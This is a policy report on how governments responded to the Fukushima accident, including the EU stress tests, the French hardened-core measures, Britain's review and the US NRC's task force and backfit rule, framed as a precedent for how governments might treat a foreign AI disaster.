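# How countries that kept nuclear power reviewed and resumed after Fukushima, and whether governments would treat a foreign AI disaster the same way

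## The Fukushima accident and the three ways governments responded

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and then a tsunami struck a six-reactor nuclear power plant on Japan's north-east coast. Three reactor cores melted, and radioactive material spread over land and sea. In April 2011 the Japanese authorities rated the accident at level 7, the highest level on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which only the 1986 Chernobyl accident had reached before. Murakami's *Recent Nuclear Policy Trends in Major Countries Post Fukushima Accident* counted 30 countries using nuclear power in May 2011, and each had to decide what to do about its own reactors.

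Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors. Their governments inspected the plants, added requirements, and allowed operation and construction to continue or restart. This report calls that response "review-and-resume". A few governments chose to close their reactors. Japan shut down all of its reactors and later restarted some. Inspectors in other countries looked for the weakness exposed at Fukushima, so this section describes the accident first.

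### What failed on 11 March 2011

A reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction stops, because the fuel keeps giving off heat, known as decay heat. The systems that remove this heat mostly depend on electricity, which the Fukushima plant lost in stages. With help from about 180 experts, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety, reconstructed those stages in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

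The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running at full power, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were down for refuelling and maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and automatically shut down the three running reactors. The earthquake also damaged switching equipment and power lines, which cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started automatically. Up to this point, the plant had responded as its designers intended.

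The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. A wave of 14 to 15 metres followed about ten minutes later. It went over the walls, wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore that cooled most of the generators, and flooded the buildings, ruining the electrical equipment on the lower floors. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Two other air-cooled generators seem to have survived the flood undamaged, but the water destroyed their switchgear, which was in a basement.

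Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from the plant's own emergency generators, a condition called station blackout. Plants of this age could cope with a blackout for eight hours on batteries. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood also cut off battery power within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators' instruments went blank, and they had no written procedure for such a case. Outside power came back to Units 1 and 2 after nine days, and to Units 3 and 4 after more than fourteen.

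The three cores lost their cooling at different times, and partly by bad luck.

- Unit 1 had a condenser that turned reactor steam back into water and returned it by gravity. The operators had stopped it just before the wave, following their procedures, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. When some status lamps came back two and a half hours later they showed the valves shut. The operators tried to reopen them, and the condenser still did not work. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, the American regulator's review of that July, thought that Unit 1 had kept its cooling for several hours. On the later reconstruction by IAEA, it had none from the moment the wave struck.
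- Unit 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam, and they kept it cool for about 35 hours. Early on 13 March the operators feared that the second pump would break and leak radioactive steam, so they turned it off, meaning to switch to a low-pressure fire pump. The relief valves that they needed for the switch would not open. Pressure rose, and the fire pump could not push water in. Workers later opened the valves with batteries collected from cars.
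- Unit 2 had a steam-driven pump as well. It lasted until the early afternoon of 14 March, nearly three days.

Without cooling, the water boiled off and the fuel's metal cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. The gas leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March, Unit 3 on 14 March and Unit 4 on 15 March. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, and Miller and colleagues called the source of its explosion unclear, but the IAEA counts it among the hydrogen explosions. Each explosion made the rescue harder. Workers had spent almost a day getting a seawater line and a power supply to Unit 1, and the explosion there damaged both within minutes of completion. The explosion at Unit 3 closed off the route the crew had planned to use to relieve the pressure in Unit 2.

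The government ordered people out within 3 kilometres on the first evening, within 10 kilometres early the next morning and within 20 kilometres by that night. On 15 March it told residents between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The IAEA puts the number of evacuees at more than 100,000. *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), puts it at over 150,000. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people. The NEA attributed no deaths to radiation, though some people died during the evacuation. The toll now includes one suspected radiation death, from lung cancer.

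### The design basis and what lay beyond it

Regulators license a nuclear plant against a design basis, the set of events, such as an earthquake or flood of a given size, that the plant must withstand. Anything more severe is a beyond-design-basis event, as station blackout was in the United States. Miller and colleagues write that US regulators had typically equated protection against design-basis events with the safety required by law, and had treated most measures against worse events as enhancements, which had to justify their cost.

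Fukushima Daiichi was originally designed for a flood 3.1 metres above sea level, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, raised its estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009 and lifted some pump motors accordingly. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake directly off the Fukushima coast, and got a wave of around 15 metres. TEPCO and other utilities asked a civil engineering society to review the models. TEPCO took no precautions against the larger wave during the review, and the regulator did not press it to. The review was still going on in March 2011, when a wave far above the design basis and close to TEPCO's trial figure hit the plant.

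The earthquake shaking at Units 1 to 5 was also well above what the designers had allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign that it did notable damage to safety equipment. A plant's safety margin is the distance between the event it was designed for and the event at which a safety function fails. Fukushima had a generous margin for shaking but very little for flooding. Nobody had been obliged to find that out, because Japan had no rule requiring owners to reassess such hazards over a plant's life.

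### The question for every reactor owner

Nuclear safety rests on layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. Two generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred will both fail one time in ten thousand, but only if their failures are independent. That calculation does not hold if a single flood can reach both, and adding a third generator in the same basement does not solve the problem. Engineers call the loss of several safeguards to one event a common cause failure. At Fukushima, one wave defeated the first three layers together and left the operators without the means to carry out the fourth, the measures for limiting an accident already under way.

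Every reactor owner therefore had to ask whether some external event could disable all the backups at once. The question applied even to owners far from any coast, who could fairly say that no tsunami would reach them. They could also fairly point out that Japan had been unusually lax, since several bodies shared responsibility for safety without clear authority, and operators and officials assumed that a severe accident would not happen. But a storm surge had flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras. According to the IAEA, plants around the world had equipment to last between 4 and 72 hours in a station blackout, while Fukushima would have needed nine days or more. INPO (2012), the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, concluded that the broader commercial industry, not just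 TEPCO, had been unprepared for such conditions.

The most telling evidence comes from Units 5 and 6 at the same site, which went through the same earthquake and tsunami without melting down. It helped that both were already shut down, but they avoided meltdown mainly because one generator, in a separate building on higher ground, survived and a cable link let Unit 6 share its power with Unit 5. The link had been added in an upgrade about ten years earlier. This favours inspection over closure, because an owner can look for a badly placed switchboard and move it. But inspectors can test a plant only against events they can imagine, and before 2011 Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible.

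### How governments responded

Nearly every country with nuclear plants inspected them after the accident. The OECD describes thorough technical assessments of all operating plants, followed by policy responses that varied much more. The table groups the main cases, with details from the NEA except for the dates of the American review.

| Response | Where | What happened | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
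| Closing reactors | Germany | Eight older reactors shut for good; a deadline for the other nine | 2011, with the deadline at the end of 2022 |
| Closing reactors | Belgium | Government dropped a ten-year extension for the three oldest reactors | 2011 |
| Review-and-resume | European Union, in most states with reactors | "Stress tests" of plants while they ran | From 2011 |
| Review-and-resume | United States | Task force reviewed the rules; reactors and licensing carried on | March to July 2011 |
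| Review-and-resume | China | Checks on all plants; no new approvals in the meantime | Frozen March 2011, resumed late 2012 |
| Review-and-resume | South Korea | Inspections, then upgrades costing about $1 billion | From 2011 |
| Japan's own shutdown | Japan | Reactors stopped one after another; restart only under new rules | Last two off in September 2013, first two back by the end of 2015 |

Japan needs its own row because the accident happened there. Its reactors went offline as each came due for maintenance, and they stayed off while a new regulator wrote stricter rules. Japan is the wrong precedent for how governments treat a foreign disaster, so the relevant choice is between the other two responses.

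Some cases fit the table badly. Taiwan reviewed its six operating reactors and found no safety concerns, and a European peer review confirmed the result, but from November 2011 its government planned to close each reactor after 40 years anyway. Italy had no reactors to close, but its voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011. Switzerland cancelled plans for new reactors and let the existing ones keep running. Kuwait gave up plans for its first reactors, and Thailand postponed its own. Classifying these cases differently would not change the general result. Six years after the accident, the NEA found nuclear policy unchanged in most countries with nuclear power.

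### What a government can stop, and what can return to normal

Saying that a country "stopped" nuclear power after Fukushima could mean any of three things. A government can shut down existing reactors, as Germany did with its eight older ones. It can stop construction, as Taiwan did in April 2014, when it suspended work on one unfinished reactor and decided to mothball its nearly complete twin. Or it can stop new approvals but leave running reactors and building sites alone, as China did. A temporary stop to new approvals is an approval freeze. A stop to operation, construction or new approvals with no planned restart is a halt.

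Reactors had supplied just under 30% of Japan's electricity in 2010, and once they were off, the country had to import large quantities of fossil fuel to replace them. China's freeze, by contrast, took no reactor out of service, so it put only future supply at risk.

"Business as usual" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that reactors keep running, that new approvals resume, or that the rules return to what they were before the accident. The United States kept its reactors running throughout and continued to handle licences, since Miller and colleagues found that neither activity posed an imminent risk. China's reactors also kept running, but approvals did not resume until late 2012, and then at a slower pace and under stricter requirements. Hardly any country went back to its old rules. Mexico, whose review found its reactors safe to continue operating, perhaps came closest. Elsewhere the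 OECD observed a general increase in safety requirements. Overall, most reactors returned to normal after Fukushima, but most countries' rules changed.

Governments may one day face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. If an AI system caused a disaster in one country, other governments could inspect the systems on their own soil, add requirements and let work continue, or they could order a halt. A halt could apply to the use of existing systems, the building of new ones, or only the permission to release new ones.

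## How the European Union tested its running reactors

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet, asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. It called the reviews "stress tests". Operators had to work out how far beyond its design basis each plant could go before its fuel was damaged, and how they could increase that margin. The reviews had no pass mark, unlike the stress tests that European supervisors were running on banks, which a bank failed if a hypothetical recession pushed its capital below a set level. The plants kept running during the reviews, except for the eight reactors that Germany had already shut.

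### Who judged whom

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to inspect or close a reactor. Under EU nuclear law it can propose safety legislation, but the operator has prime responsibility for a plant and a national regulator supervises the operator. Taking part in the tests was therefore voluntary, as the Commission's final report, *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), makes clear. All fourteen member states with working reactors took part, as did Lithuania, which was dismantling its two reactors, and two neighbouring countries, Switzerland and Ukraine.

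The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) drafted the specification for the tests in April 2011. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national regulators and the Commission, settled it with the Commission on 24 May. Operators then had from June until 31 October to examine their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators checked that work, added requirements where they saw fit, and sent their reports to Brussels by 31 December. Many regulators had already ordered quick checks in the spring, before there was a European specification.

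Until then, each country had assessed its own plants. The peer review, which ran from January to April 2012, was meant to correct for that. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes the procedure. In the first three weeks of January, the reviewers read the national reports, with at least three experts on each, and sent in more than 2,000 written questions. In February they met for two weeks in Luxembourg, with one team for each of the three technical topics, and every country's regulator had to appear before all three teams. In March, groups of eight reviewers spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant they had chosen themselves.

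No reviewer could judge their own country. The regulator under review could comment on the draft, but the visiting team decided the final text. However, governments and regulators nominated the reviewers, most of whom were regulators themselves, and each country had to confirm its visiting team. People at a public meeting in Brussels in January 2012 reasonably questioned how independent this was, since most of the reviewers came from countries going through the same examination. But the reviewers came from 24 countries, several of them without reactors, and an Austrian official represented the non-nuclear states on the eight-member board. Outsiders with no ties to regulators would have been freer to criticise harshly, but few of them could have understood a plant's safety case well enough in three weeks.

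ENSREG endorsed the results on 26 April 2012. The Commission had promised a final report for the June summit but published it on 4 October, after the reviewers had made a second round of plant visits in September. Each country then had until the end of the year to publish an action plan with dates, and the regulators reviewed one another's plans in 2013 and again in 2015. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements in place by 2015.

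The national regulators concluded that they had no technical reason to shut any plant. The Commission passed this on and added that it had no authority to make such a judgement itself. Agence Europe's *Improvements needed in nuclear safety* (2012) reported that the reactors had passed the tests, but the tests had no pass or fail result.

### What the operators had to imagine

The specification had three parts, and they follow the order in which things went wrong at Fukushima.

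The tests began with the external hazards of earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. The operator had to show that the plant met its design basis and then examine events beyond it. Reviewers judged the design basis against an event with a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, or about 0.4% over 40 years of operation. Even in regions with few earthquakes, a plant should also withstand sideways ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity.

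The next part of the tests covered losses of power and cooling, whatever their cause. Operators had to assume that the plant lost its grid connection, then its emergency generators, then its "ultimate heat sink" (the sea, river or air that absorbs the plant's heat), and then power and heat sink together. For each case, they calculated how long they had before the fuel overheated. This was clever design, because an operator who insisted that no flood could reach the generators still had to say what would happen if the generators stopped.

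According to a draft of the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012), operators of most reactor designs would have between one and ten hours to intervene in a station blackout. At Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, they would have 30 to 40 minutes, because the pumps that cool the core run on electricity. Losing only the heat sink was much less urgent, because plants that still had power typically had enough alternatives to manage for 72 hours.

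The last part assumed that all of this had failed and the core was melting. The aim at that stage is to keep radioactive material inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators had to show how they would lower the pressure in the reactor, stop hydrogen from exploding and keep the containment from bursting. They also had to show whether their staff would have written guidelines and a usable control room during this work.

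### Ten centimetres of water

As floodwater rises, a plant's safety margin usually disappears suddenly rather than gradually. A hypothetical riverside station shows why. Its design-basis flood is 5.0 metres above a reference mark. Its four emergency generators are in one building, with the door sill at 6.2 metres and the switchgear for all four one floor down. ENSREG's method was to assume higher water levels in steps and note what would stop working.

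| Water level | State of the site | Generators supplying power |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | Design-basis flood, site dry | 4 |
| 5.6 m | Water on the access roads, no deliveries | 4 |
| 6.2 m | Water at the door sill | 4 |
| 6.3 m | Water runs down into the switchgear room | 0 |

The plant keeps full emergency power throughout the 1.2-metre margin, but another ten centimetres of water would disable all four generators at once. Engineers call this a cliff edge. The plant would then depend on its batteries, so if they last eight hours, the operators have eight hours to restore power.

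The example also shows why the exercise was worth doing even where a flood seemed unlikely. A one-metre barrier at the door raises the cliff edge to 7.2 metres. A fifth generator on higher ground, with its own switchgear, leaves the plant with one working generator if a flood disables the other four. Neither is expensive by the standards of a nuclear plant, but nobody would know to build them without first examining what a flood above the design level would do.

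How much protection a 1.2-metre margin gives depends on the river. The margin is ample if the one-in-100,000-year flood is only half a metre higher than the design flood, but too small, as the margin at Fukushima was, if that flood is two metres higher.

Plants had started with different levels of flood protection. The Tihange plant in Belgium was protected against a flood expected once in 400 years, which has about a one in ten chance of occurring over 40 years of operation. Belgium agreed to raise this to the 10,000-year flood. France used a 1,000-year flood with an added margin, and argued that nobody could calculate rarer floods with enough confidence except in small river basins. Dutch law required the dykes protecting the Borssele plant to withstand a 4,000-year flood.

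The tests fell short of their own specification. Only a small number of countries assessed progressively higher floods, as ENSREG had asked. Many argued that a flood above the design level was so unlikely that they could leave it out, which the reviewers accepted only where local geography made such a flood practically impossible. On earthquakes, nearly half the countries did no proper margin assessment and offered only general statements that margins existed. ENSREG thought the short timetable was a likely reason for the missing cliff-edge studies, and noted that many of these countries still found useful improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms. That defence is fair but incomplete, because the purpose of a stress test was to look beyond the design basis. The owner of Fukushima had done so in a trial calculation and then not acted on the result.

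### What the reviewers found

The exercise produced 17 national reports. ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) puts the number of reviewers at 80. They visited one plant in each of the 17 countries in March and eight more sites in September. The Commission's total of 23 sites matches these visits if Switzerland and Ukraine are excluded. Those 23 sites held 54 reactors, or 37% of the EU's total. The peer reviewers assessed the rest from documents, although national inspectors had visited all of them.

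Accounts differ on the number of reactors, but the differences are mostly harmless. The Commission counted 132 reactors operating in the EU in October 2012 and 13 that had closed, making 145 tested. The 13 include eight in Germany and two in Lithuania; the other three seem to be old British units that closed in 2011 and 2012. Adding Switzerland's five and Ukraine's fifteen brings the total to 165. Nuclear Engineering International gave 140 plants in 17 countries, which seems to combine a rounded figure for the EU alone with a list of countries that includes Switzerland and Ukraine. Britain counted 33 reactors of its own, against 19 in the Commission's list, presumably because it included reactors that no longer generated electricity.

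The Commission also published a tally of what was missing, which EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012) reprinted. The percentages are shares of the 145.

| Shortcoming | Reactors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake design not based on a 10,000-year event | 54 | 37% |
| Flood design not based on a 10,000-year event | 62 | 43% |
| Earthquake studies without the 0.1 g minimum | 65 | 45% |
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive general devastation | 81 | 56% |
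| Earthquake sensors on site missing or in need of improvement | 121 | 83% |
| Less than an hour to act after a station blackout | 5 | 3% |
| Emergency procedures that did not cover every state of the plant, such as shutdown | 57 | 39% |
| Severe-accident guidelines missing or incomplete | 79 | 54% |
| No passive protection against hydrogen explosions | 40 | 28% |
| No filtered vent to relieve pressure in the containment | 32 | 22% |
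| No backup emergency control room | 24 | 17% |

The 121 reactors in the row on earthquake sensors include many whose sensors needed improvement; only ten had no sensors. The Commission's main report gives four reactors, not five, with less than an hour to respond after a blackout, which matches the number of units named at Olkiluoto and Forsmark.

The rows on hydrogen and filtered vents are the most troubling because the problems these measures address were already known in 2011. Governments had agreed on measures to protect plants after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, but the Commission found that in many cases operators had still not carried them out. Passive hydrogen devices use a catalyst to turn the gas back into water without power or an operator. A year after explosions in three reactor buildings in Japan, 40 European reactors did not have them. The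 tests revealed little that was new to engineers, but they identified which known measures each reactor lacked.

The reviewers found no sign that any plant failed to meet the terms of its licence. This finding is only partly reassuring, because Tihange also met the terms of its licence, which required protection only against a 400-year flood.

### The bill

The Commission estimated that improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor, and between €10 billion and €25 billion for all 132. At those per-reactor costs, the total would be about €4 billion to €26 billion, so the upper ends roughly agree but the lower ends do not. A total of €10 billion requires an average of €76 million per reactor, two and a half times the stated minimum. The Commission did not explain the gap. Perhaps it assumed that few reactors would need only the cheapest improvements, which would be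 reasonable, but then €10 billion is a guess based on the mix of plants rather than a minimum.

Agence Europe reported up to €30 billion for 145 reactors. That is close to 145 times €200 million, or €29 billion, so its higher figure probably includes the closed reactors, even though nobody was going to spend €200 million on a reactor that was being dismantled.

All these estimates extend the French regulator's figures to other countries with different reactors, and the Commission left it to the national action plans to confirm them. They are still good enough to show that, for the owner of a working plant with decades of life left, upgrading was nearly always cheaper than closing. Even €200 million was a small fraction of the price of a new reactor, which already ran to several billion euros.

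### France builds a hardened core

France had 58 of the 145 reactors, all owned by Électricité de France (EDF). The French regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), reported in January 2012 that no plant needed to shut down immediately, but that the plants could keep running only if EDF quickly made them more robust. In June 2012, ASN issued binding orders requiring EDF to do so.

The main demand was for a "hardened core", a limited set of equipment at each reactor that must keep working in an earthquake or flood well beyond the one the plant was designed for. It includes a diesel generator in its own protected building, a separate water supply, and the pumps, instruments and command post needed to use them. EDF could not rebuild entire plants to withstand a larger flood, but it could address common cause failure by building a small part of each plant to a much higher standard and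 making sure that this part was enough to keep the fuel cool. The Commission's draft technical summary lists Belgium, Germany, Switzerland and one Finnish plant as already having bunkered systems of this kind.

The second demand was for a rapid-response force. EDF set up the *Force d'action rapide nucléaire*, with about 300 people at four regional bases equipped with pumps, generators and vehicles. They must be able to reach any French plant within 24 hours. ASN wanted the force to be able to help a single reactor by the end of 2012 and every reactor on a site at once by the end of 2014. American companies concentrated more on portable equipment of this sort, while the French wanted both portable equipment and fixed concrete structures.

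The force was ready more or less on time, with the six-reactor site at Gravelines following a little later. Construction took longer. The protected diesels were due by the end of 2018, but EDF missed that date, ASN allowed it two more years, and the last of them came into service around the start of 2021. EDF is fitting the rest of the hardened core, including new systems to cool the containment and hold molten fuel, during the ten-yearly safety reviews that each reactor needs in order to run past 40 years. Those reviews will continue into the early 2030s for the older, smaller reactors and until about 2040 for the larger ones.

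In 2026, fifteen years after the accident, the French hardened core is still incomplete. One can defend the schedule because fitting the work into planned outages saves money and keeps a large part of France's electricity supply online, and because the generators and the response force, which deal with the failures seen at Fukushima, came first. But in practice, "as quickly as possible" has meant anything from three years to nearly thirty.

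### Britain reviews itself first

The British government asked Mike Weightman, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, to report on what the accident meant for the United Kingdom. He published interim findings in May 2011, before the European tests had formally begun. He then led the IAEA's fact-finding mission to Japan and published a final report with 38 recommendations in the autumn. He saw no reason to curtail the operation of British plants, but he recommended that operators review their flood studies, backup power, emergency control centres and ability to cope when a site is cut off.

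Britain had some reason to be calm. Most of its reactors used carbon dioxide gas as a coolant and contained a large mass of graphite, which heats up slowly and gives operators more time after a loss of power. Its regulator also sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them, while most European countries write detailed rules. An order to reconsider a hazard therefore fitted easily into the British system.

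After the Commission reported in October 2012, Weightman, who headed the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), replied in *UK chief nuclear inspector's response to European Commission stress test report* (ONR, 2012). He called the European tests a valuable exercise that reinforced what his own reviews had already found. His reply was polite, but it suggests that the tests added little for a country with an active regulator.

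Britain's review found no reason to curtail operation, but it still led to one plant shutting down temporarily. Dungeness B stands on a shingle beach in Kent, and its owner's studies after Fukushima indicated that the shingle bank gave less protection from the sea than previously thought. The owner took the plant off line for some weeks in 2013 and built a better flood wall.

### The critics and the replies

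Environmental groups and some politicians thought the tests were far too lenient. Greens/EFA's *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), a statement by the Green group in the European Parliament, complained that the Commission's leaked drafts admitted serious deficiencies in many reactors but proposed no closures. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) went through individual plants and accused the reviewers of complacency. It also quoted Günther Oettinger, the energy commissioner in charge, as saying that upgrades can reduce the risk but "never completely eliminate it".

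The critics were right about the facts on closures, but their complaint is really about the tests' mandate. The tests had no pass mark, so no reactor could fail them. Governments designed them that way because they did not intend to let Brussels decide which reactors ran. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, objected more precisely that the tests had no direct effect on plants and that ENSREG had no say over extending the lives of even the oldest ones. The regulators did not dispute this, but answered that national regulators had the legal power to order improvements and were using it, as the French orders of June 2012 show.

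Early on, the Commission and ENSREG split the work into a safety track, for natural disasters and technical failures, and a security track, for sabotage and terrorism, which went to a closed group of national experts. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that this group had evaluated how well the reactors could resist attack and that its conclusions were left out of the public report. ENSREG's report did leave them out, but according to the Commission, the group never looked at individual plants and only compared national methods, such as those for physical protection and cyber-attacks. The Commission published a summary of the group's advice in October 2012. The Commission was closely involved in the work, and if its account is right, officials were not withholding a list of vulnerable reactors, because none had been made. The lack of an assessment may be the more serious criticism, since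 national secrecy is a much better reason for not publishing an assessment than for not making one.

Neither of the two tracks fully covered aircraft crashes. The regulators said the tests had covered them indirectly, because the specification included loss of power and cooling from any cause, including a crash. That reasoning holds for a crash that cuts the cables, but not for one that breaks the containment or pours burning fuel into the buildings, because the damage then goes well beyond lost power. Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands examined crashes explicitly. Regulators require new reactors to withstand the crash of a large aircraft without releasing radioactive material outside the containment. For older reactors, a Commission seminar in September 2012 found that countries used different methods and got inconsistent results. The Commission asked ENSREG to work urgently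 on a common approach, which amounts to conceding that the tests had not covered crashes adequately.

The tests also left out evacuation planning. In the EU, 111 reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. Campaigners asked the reviewers to examine emergency plans for the area outside the plants, and ENSREG replied that the subject was important but beyond its mandate. The Commission ordered a study of these plans.

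The stress tests also did not cover ageing. They assessed what a flood or an earthquake would do to a plant on the assumption that its equipment was in the condition its documents described. In the summer of 2012, inspectors at Doel 3 in Belgium found thousands of flaw indications in the steel of the reactor vessel, the one component that has no backup. The stress tests had not included a search for such flaws. In its October report, the Commission cited the case as a reason to keep checking the condition of plants and recommended that future reviews take ageing into account.

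Regulators also criticized the Commission for claiming too much. ASN (2012) regretted how the Commission had drawn its conclusions and complained that they ignored some important peer-review recommendations. World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement* reported that other regulators were unhappy too. The disagreement was partly about authority. The regulators had run the tests as an exchange among professionals, but the Commission used the results to list shortcomings and argue for new EU law.

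### From a single test to a recurring one

The European Commission had a case for new law. Its first account of the tests, the *Interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011), pointed out that the EU had no common safety standards for nuclear plants. The Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009 mostly set out who was responsible for what, and twelve member states had missed the July 2011 deadline for putting even that into national law. The Commission received 134 replies when it asked for views on stronger rules. More than 90% of respondents thought common European rules were important and 76% wanted the existing ones reinforced, although the industry was more divided. These figures are weak evidence of what Europeans wanted, because they cover only people who chose to reply.

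The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013), written to support the new proposal, made a better argument. It compared the official inquiries into Three Mile Island and Fukushima and found the same institutional failures 32 years apart, including reliance on voluntary self-regulation and reluctance to add safety measures to existing reactors because of the cost. Industry had not taken up the old lessons voluntarily, and regulators had not forced it to. The backlog that the stress tests uncovered in Europe fitted that description well.

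The member states adopted the amended law, Directive 2014/87/Euratom, in July 2014. It strengthened the independence of regulators and required a full safety review of each plant at least every ten years. It also set the objective that reactors must prevent accidents and, if one happens anyway, avoid radioactive releases that are too early for emergency measures outside the plant to be carried out in time, or so large that those measures could not be limited in area or time. This objective is a design requirement for reactors licensed for construction after August 2014. For older reactors it is a reference point, and their owners must make the improvements that are "reasonably practicable". The effect on older reactors therefore depends largely on how national regulators interpret that phrase. A filtered vent clearly qualifies, but rebuilding a containment to withstand an airliner crash probably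 does not.

The directive also made peer review a regular requirement. ENSREG had warned in 2012 that the stress tests had taken very significant resources and that countries could not repeat such an exercise often, so the directive introduced a smaller version. At least every six years from 2017, member states must choose one technical subject, assess their own plants on it, and let the other countries examine the results. For the first round they chose ageing, which the stress tests had left out, and national experts examined one another's programmes for ageing cables, pipes and reactor vessels in 2017 and 2018. The second round covered fire protection, with national reports in 2023 and the peer review in 2024. Countries are working through its findings in 2026, and the third round is due by 2029.

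Governments are now required to do what they agreed to do voluntarily in 2011. But topical reviews, like the 2011 tests, have no pass mark, and ENSREG and the Commission still cannot close a reactor that does badly.

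## How the United States reviewed its rules while licensing continued

Unlike the European Commission, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the power to close a reactor. It licenses every commercial reactor in the country and can amend, suspend or revoke a licence. Five commissioners appointed by the president vote on its rules and larger decisions. In March 2011 the United States had 104 operating reactors, more than any other country. Twenty-three of them had the same early type of containment, Mark I, as five of the six units at Fukushima Daiichi.

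### Six officials and ninety days

On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered a two-phase review. A small group of staff had about 90 days to find out whether anything needed fixing immediately. A longer study would follow once the facts from Japan were clearer.

Six senior officials under Charles Miller formed the Near-Term Task Force and reported on 12 July. They interviewed colleagues for more than 100 hours and went with inspectors to two plants, but they kept the industry out of the drafting. They skipped the usual review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside experts. The task force looked only for weaknesses with a clear link to Fukushima. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC had also ordered general improvements, some of which it later withdrew because they did little for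 safety.

The task force called the American rules a "patchwork". The NRC had added to them piece by piece, so binding rules covered some severe events, such as blackouts and large fires, while only promises from the industry covered others. For example, the guidelines for handling a melting core were voluntary, and NRC inspectors who checked them in spring 2011 found that plants applied them unevenly.

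The report made 12 overarching recommendations. The first was to replace the patchwork of rules with a single coherent framework. The others covered earthquakes and floods, blackouts, vents, hydrogen, spent fuel pools, emergency procedures and plans, and NRC inspections.

### The sentence that most commissioners accepted

The task force also concluded that an accident like Fukushima was unlikely in the United States, and that continued operation and licensing "do not pose an imminent risk". Given this finding, none of the five commissioners proposed to shut reactors or stop issuing licences when they voted on the report that summer.

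Jaczko complained in the voting record, NRC's *Near-Term Report and Recommendations for Agency Actions Following the Events in Japan* (2011), that most of the commissioners had accepted the finding about imminent risk without further scrutiny but wanted more analysis of every recommendation for closing the safety gaps. He called the finding the most profound statement in the report and wanted the Commission to challenge it as hard as it challenged the rest, even if everyone agreed with it in the end. He asked for a vote on each recommendation within 90 days, and for the NRC and the industry to finish the work by 2016.

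He had a point about consistency. If six people working for 90 days without outside review could be trusted to conclude that 104 reactors were safe to run, it is odd to say they had worked too fast to be trusted on anything else. But if the danger is not imminent, a regulator has time to check a remedy before imposing it on a hundred plants, and experience after Three Mile Island showed that remedies can be useless.

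The other commissioners gave their own reasons. Kristine Svinicki noted that the paper contained the views of six authors and no recommendation from the rest of the staff. George Apostolakis argued that the tsunami had not been unthinkable, because there was growing evidence that the Japanese had misused the historical record when they set the plant's design basis. He wanted the NRC to balance adding new events to American design bases with checking that the existing design bases were correct. William Ostendorff did not believe the existing framework was broken.

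On 19 August the Commission told the staff to rank the recommendations within 45 days. Borchardt (2011), in *Prioritization of Recommended Actions to Be Taken in Response to Fukushima*, sorted them into three tiers. The first tier, which was to start without unnecessary delay, covered blackouts, vents, fuel-pool instruments, and new studies of earthquakes and floods. The first orders went out on 12 March 2012, eight months after the report and five months after Jaczko's target for the votes. The dispute had also become personal. In October 2011 the four other commissioners complained to the White House about how Jaczko ran the agency, and he left in July 2012.

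### When the NRC must count the cost

The NRC's backfit rule limits when the agency can impose a new requirement, called a backfit, on a plant that already has a licence. The staff must first show that the change would substantially increase safety, and then that the increase justifies the cost.

The most important exception to the rule concerns adequate protection, the level of safety that US law requires the NRC to ensure. If a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection, the NRC may not consider the cost. Congress never defined the term, so in practice a majority of the commissioners decides what counts as adequate, and they can change that definition without a cost test.

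If the staff propose a $10 million pump and three of the five commissioners consider it necessary for adequate protection, every plant must buy one. If three instead consider it an improvement to plants that are already safe enough, the staff must show that it is worth $10 million, which is hard when the pump guards against an accident that nobody expects.

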